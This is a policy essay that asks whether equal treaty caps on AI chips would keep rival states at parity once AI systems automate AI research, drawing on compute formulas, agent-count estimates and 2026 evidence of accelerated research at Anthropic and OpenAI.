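# Automated AI Research and Parity Under Equal Chip Caps

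## Chip caps, research talent and the question of parity

A chip cap is a treaty limit on the AI computing hardware that a state may own or run. Two rival states might agree to one because each fears what the other will build and both can count hardware, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles. An equal cap would give each side the same computing capacity rather than the same number of chips, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. But a state with more or better researchers might still get much further with the same capacity.

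Automated researchers complicate this picture. These are AI systems that do the work of human AI researchers with little or no human help. They run on the same chips that the treaty counts, so a state short of talent could use part of its chip allowance for research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judgement that go into AI research, whether they come from people or machines. That might make up for the shortage, but it might also help the state with the better AI systems most. The question of parity is whether equal hardware would keep two states roughly equal in AI capability once hardware can also supply research labour.

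### The inputs to AI progress

Developers train a modern AI model by using chips to adjust its internal numbers (its weights) until its output is close to what they want. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or to write a program, is called inference, and it mostly uses the same kinds of chip.

An AI model's capability depends on the amount of computation, or compute, as well as on algorithms and data. Algorithms include the model's design, the training procedure, and techniques for getting more out of a finished model, such as letting it reason for longer before it answers. Data includes text, code and images from people, and now also material written by other models and problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers and engineers improve the algorithms and data, but they need chips to do it, because many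 promising ideas fail and often only a trial shows which. The chip time used for these trials is called experiment compute.

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability a given amount of computation yields. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose States A and B each have chips that supply 100 units of computation a month when they sign a treaty. Both use the same methods, with an efficiency of 1, so each has 100 units of effective compute. A year later, State A's researchers have found methods that need a quarter of the computation for the same result, and State B's have found methods that need half. State A's efficiency is now 4 and State B's is 2, so State A has 400 units of effective compute and State B has 200. Inspectors would still find 100 units of hardware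 in each country. State B would need 200 units of hardware, double the cap, to match State A without better methods.

Real differences of this size could open quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If efficiency multiplies by *g* each year and the follower's methods are *t* years behind the leader's, then under equal caps the leader has *g*^*t* times as much effective compute. A six-month lag would give the leader about 1.7 times as much at the bottom of that range and about 7.7 times as much at the top.

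A range that wide shows how poorly researchers can measure this quantity. The estimates also cover years when AI companies were adding chips rapidly. A cap would end that growth, so progress under a treaty might be slower. The multiplication is also a simplification, because some methods save far more on large training runs than on small ones, and a saving in training need not bring an equal saving in inference.

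### Why negotiators would look to chips first

Chips are physical objects that are hard to make, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that these factories depend on a handful of suppliers for specialised memory and for lithography machines, which print the circuits. A relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

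They have nothing comparable for algorithms. A researcher can carry an important idea across a border in their head. Finished models are nearly as portable, because the weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Even a state that deleted every copy of a model or dataset might be unable to prove it to a rival.

Barnett thinks tracking new chip production would be considerably easier than finding chips that manufacturers have already sold. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, governments that expect a ban may stockpile beforehand, and some chips may be in military data centres that no state wants foreign inspectors to enter. A state that had declared all its chips would still have to convince its rival that it had done so.

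Even a perfectly enforced cap would leave much unrestricted. Chip owners would still decide how to divide their chips among training new models, serving customers, running experiments and running automated researchers. Each state would also keep the models, data and secret methods it had when it signed, and could continue to hire researchers from abroad. Two states could therefore comply fully but start with unequal AI systems and use their chips for different purposes.

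### Chip caps, training limits and research restrictions

Proposals for AI agreements often combine measures that limit different things. A chip cap limits how much hardware a state has. A training limit forbids any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. A research restriction forbids certain kinds of work, such as research that makes AI systems more capable in general, regardless of how much hardware the work needs.

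A state could obey a chip cap, a training limit or a research restriction and still do what one of the others forbids. A chip cap alone would let it use all its permitted chips for one enormous training run. A training limit alone would let it own ten times as many chips as its rival and use them to run automated researchers, because running a finished model is inference, which a training limit doesn't cover. A research restriction alone would let it buy more chips and train ever larger models with existing methods.

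The regime that Barnett describes, which draws on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines a limit on training with restrictions on research. States would gather all but small clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track new production so that chips went only there, but the core of the plan doesn't set equal national quotas. The plan restricts research because better methods let developers build a dangerous model with less computation. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the training limit, and at some point a dangerous model might need only a single consumer graphics card. Barnett concludes that some restrictions on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

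A chip cap becomes less restrictive over time in the same way. If a treaty fixes the amount of hardware and efficiency triples each year, each side's effective compute grows ninefold in two years. Such a cap could keep two states level with each other if their methods improved at the same rate, but both would still gain effective compute.

Automated researchers also make a restriction on research harder to enforce. Barnett suggests that governments could enforce one by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can currently advance the frontier, and a state that recruited many of them into a secret programme might struggle to hide it. These checks don't work well when AI systems do the research. A leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, Barnett writes, but only a few to run, and a model able to automate AI research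 could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to do more than locate and count chips. They would also need to find out what the chips were doing and distinguish AI research from other data-centre work, which would be much more intrusive.

### US-China talks in early December 2026

No treaty capped AI chips in the United States or China in early December 2026, and the two governments' AI announcements dealt with other subjects. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on November 19, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

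After the Beijing meeting, Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When reporters asked what kind, he said only that they were the standard ones (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). The September meeting went somewhat further. The two sides agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is the Trump administration's term for AI), which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

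The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen pointed out on November 28 that neither government had explained how this would work in practice (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

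The signals on wider safety rules conflicted. Trump said that he and Xi wanted to work together on them (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", a general commitment that falls far short of a limit on hardware. But at the Shenzhen talks Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

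American chip policy conflicted with an equal cap. AsiaOne reported that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from the company's second tier. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. (Because chips can be rented, a cap would have to cover those a state uses as well as those it owns.) Bessent said that American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. To accept an equal cap, Washington would have to give up a hardware advantage it was working to preserve, and it would presumably want to know what other advantages it would still have. Beijing would want to know this too. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs and the trade truce still to discuss.

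### Two arguments about automated research

One argument holds that automation would make an equal cap fairer than it looks. It runs as follows:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. A state obtains the labour of these systems by running them on chips, so more chips mean more research labour.
3. The treaty gives both states the same chips.
4. Therefore both states can have the same research labour, and a difference in human talent stops mattering much.

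In a hypothetical example, State A has 1,000 skilled researchers and State B has 250, an advantage of four to one. Each state then sets aside the same number of chips for automated researchers and gets 10,000 researcher-equivalents from them. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher's output over the same period. State A now has 11,000 in total and State B has 10,250, so State A's advantage has shrunk to about 7%.

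The sum adds people and machines as if they were interchangeable. If the best human researchers contribute something machines cannot, such as a sense of which problems are worth working on, State A's advantage in people could still matter however many automated researchers each side ran.

The opposing argument holds that automation would drive the two states apart:

1. A better AI system does more research, or better research, on each chip.
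2. More and better research produces better AI systems, without any additional chips.
3. One state automates its research first, and the other cannot quickly copy what it has.
4. Therefore the state that starts first improves faster on the same chips, and its lead grows.

Both arguments start from the premises that AI can do AI research and that this labour requires chips. They differ on how much research a chip yields. The equalising argument works only if the yield is about the same in both countries, which its premises, as stated, do not guarantee. If State A's systems did twice as much work per chip as State B's in the example above, State A would have 21,000 researcher-equivalents and State B would have 10,250. Almost all of this roughly two-to-one gap would come from software quality rather than human talent.

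The dividing argument has a gap too. Its first two premises describe a loop in which better systems do better research, which produces better systems, but the loop can slow down as well as accelerate. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the leader's progress slows, and a follower still making the easier discoveries may catch up. The leader's automated researchers may also produce more ideas than a fixed stock of chips can test. The third premise depends on secrecy, since a follower that could steal or download the leader's model would have researchers of the same quality almost at once.

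## How chips are turned into research labour

The equalising and dividing arguments differ on how much research a state gets from each chip. A short formula separates the quantities involved:

*L* = *q* × *aK* / *c*

Here *K* is the stock of chips that the treaty allows, *a* is the share of them that the state uses to run automated researchers, and *c* is the number of chips that one running copy of the model uses, so *aK*/*c* copies are at work at any moment. Each copy produces *q* times as much as one human researcher over the same period, so *L* is the state's automated research labour in researcher-equivalents.

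A cap on chips doesn't cap research labour, because engineers can learn to run more copies of a model on the same chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty allows a state one million chips, the state gives 20% of them to automated researchers, and each copy needs four chips (*c* = 4). The state can then run 50,000 copies. If each copy does as much as one human researcher, *q* is 1 and the state has 50,000 researcher-equivalents. If its engineers then learn to run the same model with a tenth of the computation, *c* falls to 0.4 and the same 200,000 chips run 500,000 copies. (A value below 1 is normal, because a chip can work on several copies' tasks at once.) Getting back to 50,000 copies through hardware limits alone would require cutting the cap to 100,000 chips.

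When two states have the same *K*, the ratio between their numbers of automated researchers doesn't depend on it. Suppose each has a million chips. State A gives 30% of them to automated researchers and needs two chips per copy, so it runs 150,000 copies. State B gives 20% and needs four chips per copy, so it runs 50,000. State A's larger share accounts for a factor of 1.5 of this threefold difference, and either government could decide to change its share. The remaining factor of two comes from software.

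### What moves each term

Negotiators would need a common unit for *K*. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research group Epoch AI on the hardware available to leading developers, uses H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic that suits AI) by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

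Two stocks that are equal in this unit may still run different numbers of copies. A chip generating text must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory, so memory speed matters as well as arithmetic speed. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

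The number of chips needed for each copy, *c*, depends mainly on the model's size and how efficiently engineers run it. It also depends on how fast each copy runs, since an operator can often choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones.

Leaving quality aside, *q* depends on hours, speed and the length of reasoning. A copy can run for all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. It may also produce text faster than a person thinks, but it may need far more text to reach the same result. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a case in which the first systems able to automate AI research must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

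The table applies some of these changes to the state with one million chips.

| Case | Share of chips (*a*) | Chips per copy (*c*) | Output per copy (*q*) | Researcher-equivalents (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 4 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Tenfold saving in computation | 20% | 0.4 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Twice the share of chips | 40% | 4 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Copies need 1,000 times as long for the same work | 20% | 4 | 0.001 | 50 |

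In the formula, each additional copy adds as much labour as the first. In practice, researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and some steps can't start until others have finished. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, represent this by raising the number of parallel researchers to a power, with 0.6 as their central assumption. At that value, replacing each researcher with 30 equally good copies would multiply a laboratory's effective labour by 30^0.6, or about 7.7, while replacing each with one copy that thought 30 times as fast would multiply it by 30. The laboratory would need about 290 copies at ordinary speed to match each fast one.

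On the same assumption, going from 50,000 copies to 500,000 would raise effective labour about fourfold rather than tenfold. The exponent is a judgement and could be quite wrong. Even so, two states with the same *L* may not have equally useful workforces if one has many slow copies and the other has a few fast ones. Davidson and Houlden then discount both gains further because experiments also limit progress. They conclude that 30 times as many copies would speed up software progress by 2.8 times, while 30 times the thinking speed would speed it up by 5.5 times.

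### Estimates of how many copies could run

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more chips than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run a great many copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes an early estimate of about 300,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, each producing ten words a second. Forethought estimated that the number for a frontier model of early 2025 was probably in the hundreds of thousands, at about the same speed, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years as training runs grew.

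Those estimates assume that every chip in the training cluster runs copies, leaving none to train a successor at the same time. They also assume that training clusters keep growing, which a chip cap might prevent. Under a cap, the number of copies could grow only through better software or a larger share of the existing chips.

In a newer estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to work out how many advanced AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once. With the most capable models of autumn 2026, the agents could work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because an agent working nonstop works 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, this is equivalent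 to roughly 33 million to 167 million agents.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model, Li and Bye's central estimate for the same hardware was about 1.9 billion agents. That is 11 to 57 times as many. The choice of model alone can thus change *c* by more than any likely dispute over a cap's exact level, though the agents that use less compute may do worse research.

These totals cover world production and every use of AI. If one state had a quarter of the chips and gave a fifth of its share to AI research, it could run about 1.7 million to 8.3 million agents on the most capable models. Li and Bye count agents and hours and note that the quality of the work varies, so the figures are weak evidence about *q*.

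AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the research behind a scenario of very fast AI progress, puts more weight on speed. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about one million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million copies at human speed, but the parallel penalty makes one million fast copies considerably more useful than 50 million slow ones. The forecast relies on large efficiency gains before then and on chips specialised for inference, so it is weaker evidence about present hardware than Li and Bye's estimate.

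### How quickly the same work gets cheaper

Prices give one indication of how quickly *c* might fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

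Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems but 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. The decline also slowed, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

A state with a fixed chip stock would get only the part of this saving that comes from developers finding better methods, which let its existing chips do more. Prices also fall when newer chips do more work per dollar and when companies accept smaller profit margins on the services they sell, but neither helps a state that has already reached its cap.

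In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes for the period from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open models, which are hard to sell at a large mark-up because any company can run them. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with an improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. On a log scale, that is about half to two-thirds of the total decline.

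Forethought similarly estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. This rate falls between estimates for training efficiency, which doubles every eight months, and running costs, which halve about every four months. The training figure leaves out later refinements to a trained model, and the running-cost figure includes some savings from hardware and pricing.

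If *c* fell 13-fold a year, in line with the price trend, the state with 50,000 copies could run about 8.5 million on the same chips after two years. If it fell threefold a year, in line with the algorithmic trend, the state could run 450,000. The threefold figure is the better guide for a capped state, but it comes from an earlier period and a different set of tests than Roodman and Bye's. Algorithms may have improved faster in 2026, and automated research could itself raise the rate.

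Both trends hold performance constant, but a state seeking the best automated researchers would want the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose between three- and 18-fold a year because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. On the science test that Roodman and Bye also used, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. Under a cap, a state could use more computing power per copy only by running fewer copies or taking chips from other uses.

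Shorter reasoning can offset some of this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The April 2025 model produced about 43 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the December 2025 model about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because the later model's tokens were more expensive.

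### Competing uses of capped chips

Chips that are running automated researchers can't run experiments, train new models or serve customers at the same time. Without a cap, a developer can buy or rent more hardware when these uses compete for chips, but a state at its cap has to take chips from one use to expand another.

Suppose the state with one million chips gives 20% to automated researchers, 30% to experiments, 30% to training and 20% to customers. Its 50,000 researcher copies then have 300,000 chips for experiments, or six each. If the state doubles the number of copies by taking chips from experiments, each copy has only one. If each copy instead needed only a tenth as many chips to run, the state could run 500,000 copies, but they would share the same 300,000 experiment chips, or 0.6 each. How much this scarcity slows research depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

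Training competes with research labour for chips over time as well as at any one moment. If a state used a cluster to train a model for six months and then to run automated researchers for six months, its average research workforce over the year would be half its size in the second period. If it never trained a new model, it would keep the larger workforce all year but couldn't benefit from discoveries that only a new training run can exploit.

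Computing power that serves customers may be the hardest to move to research. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the computing power in their projection served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. At those prices, moving one percentage point of the total from customers to research would cost roughly $130 billion to $265 billion a year in revenue. They warn that demand might not grow enough to support such revenue, in which case the loss would be smaller.

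A government also might not control the chips that count against its cap. Epoch AI points out that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can't use a large portion of Google's computing power, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for other purposes. If one government could requisition private chips and the other had to buy them back from their users, the first could raise *a* much faster in a crisis.

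### What counts as one researcher?

The formula treats *q* as a number that can be looked up. This is nearly true for hours and speed, but quality is much harder to convert. If each of a thousand mediocre copies does a hundredth of what an average researcher does, the formula counts them as ten researcher-equivalents. Whether they could replace even one excellent researcher depends on the work.

Copies of a model can divide up a job such as repairing a thousand separate faults in a program, and may finish far sooner than one person. When the job is to find a single new idea, the value of extra copies depends heavily on whether anyone can recognise the idea. If a thousand copies each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, at least one succeeds about 63% of the time, which is useful if checking every answer takes little compute. But copies of one model tend to share blind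 spots, so their chances are not independent. And when the only check is a long training run, a thousand proposals of which one is good may be less useful than a single proposal from someone with good judgement.

Human researchers differ greatly too. Davidson and Houlden expect the best researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. A state's total research labour would therefore change by more than a factor of 30 depending on whether the unit was the best researcher or an average one. The unit could also shift over time, because a person who works with AI tools in 2026 can probably do more in a week than the same person could have in 2023.

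AI systems and people also have different strengths. A copy might write code better than any human colleague yet choose poor experiments. Davidson and Houlden therefore count AI systems as equal to a given number of human researchers if both would have the same effect on the pace of AI progress. This reduces very uneven abilities to a single number, but the number then depends on everything else that affects progress, including the supply of chips for experiments. The same copies could count for more in a laboratory with spare experiment chips than in one without.

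The conversion becomes more speculative when software makes each copy more capable. A doubling of training efficiency lets a developer train a better model on the same hardware, and Davidson and Houlden estimate how many more copies of the old model would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on two, or a fourfold increase in copies. The evidence gives a range of 3.2-fold to 5.7-fold, which widens to about 360-fold to 5,800-fold after five doublings of training efficiency.

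## How much AI research was automated by late 2026

AI companies were already using chips for research labour in 2026, and outsiders had begun to measure the gains. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the abilities of AI models, worked inside the company for eleven weeks between August and October. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

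### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

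The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate of about two also drew on other evidence, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

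When the team included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 probably understates it.

People outside the company would have struggled to see the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The scores of unreleased models made that reading hard to defend. A rival government that could test only public models would also struggle to see the change.

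METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying the information could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz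 notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and capabilities work.

A smaller dispute shows how hard it would be to use a speed-up as a legal trigger. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic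 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From faster progress to research labour

A doubled pace of progress implies much more than a doubling of research labour, because labour is only one of the inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, first separates better methods from additional hardware. Suppose that each used to add one doubling of effective compute a year. If hardware still adds one and the total rises from two to four, methods must now add three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the earlier growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to two to three times, because the size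 of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step accounts for experiments. Cotra assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so with experiment compute fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. It should take even more after several months of fast progress, because researchers have used up the easier discoveries. Cotra settles on about ten times as much labour, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

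That tenfold gain is like having each researcher work ten times as fast, rather than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra acknowledges that it is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square root. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take only about five times the labour if the pace rose with labour to the power of two-thirds, but 27 times if the power were one-third.

None of this directly shows what would happen under a chip cap. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute, but Anthropic's compute could still have been growing. In the example above, a company that could add no hardware would go from four doublings a year to three. It would still progress 1.5 times as fast as it did before AI sped up its research, if its researchers could keep up their pace without extra chips for experiments.

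### Code, surveys and small experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and edit software. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

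Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing old faults. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that, by the supervising engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. This work is useful, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the development of Anthropic's next model by the same amount. Researchers also have to choose problems, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results, and producing eight times as much code doesn't make any of these steps eight times faster. People must also review the code, and Anthropic expects review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than they can read it.

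Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids the problem with counting lines but introduces others. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find it difficult to judge such effects.

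Controlled trials can instead underestimate how much AI helps. In a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, 30% to 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR treats its estimate as a likely lower bound on the speedup.

A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model avoids both problems by fixing the task in advance. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, then repeatedly rewrites and times it to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

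A 52-fold gain on a small practice problem doesn't mean a developer could make its largest training runs 52 times cheaper, because engineers have presumably already found many of the available savings in those runs.

Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

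Those 800 hours are about ten times what two people work in a normal week, so the comparison is better evidence of what a developer can do with chips than of how good one agent is. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves.

### Long tasks and research judgement

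A model's time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI ability, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon for METR's largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

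Those tasks have checkable answers, which also makes the skills involved easier to train. Developers can let a model attempt a coding problem many times and reward the attempts that pass the tests, but they have no comparable test for whether a new research direction is promising. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

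OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest much shorter horizons than METR's 27 hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures the company released in November, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. If agents succeed about half the time at that length, their 50% horizon is roughly a tenth of METR's. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. That would be a serious weakness for a state at its chip cap, which needs better inference code to run more copies of its agents.

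*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same OpenAI data, along with figures from Google, to argue that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. Naam finds that the tasks models finish 80% of the time inside the two companies are much shorter than the models' general benchmark scores would predict, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. This gap is good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can be trusted with any 27-hour job. It doesn't contradict METR's finding that models are improving quickly, because a model can improve quickly on real work while starting from a much lower level.

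Anthropic has also run a limited test of research judgement. It asked various models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the one from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the results are evidence that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

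### Help, replacement and full automation

Automation can mean that AI speeds up human researchers, replaces most of them, or runs the whole research cycle, from choosing problems to training the next model. The distinction matters for parity because if AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, a state with 1,000 researchers still has four times the research labour of a state with 250. To shrink the gap, AI has to do research that doesn't depend on the number of people directing it.

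The evidence that AI speeds up human researchers is strong, at least at Anthropic. METR's benchmark analysis, the staff's own estimates and the tests on fixed tasks all indicate a speedup, though they differ on its size. OpenAI reports a similar change. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

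AI had replaced people in parts of the work, such as writing code, but not in most of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is performed by AI. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in September, according to Anthropic. A share of the work doesn't convert directly into researcher-equivalents. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast.

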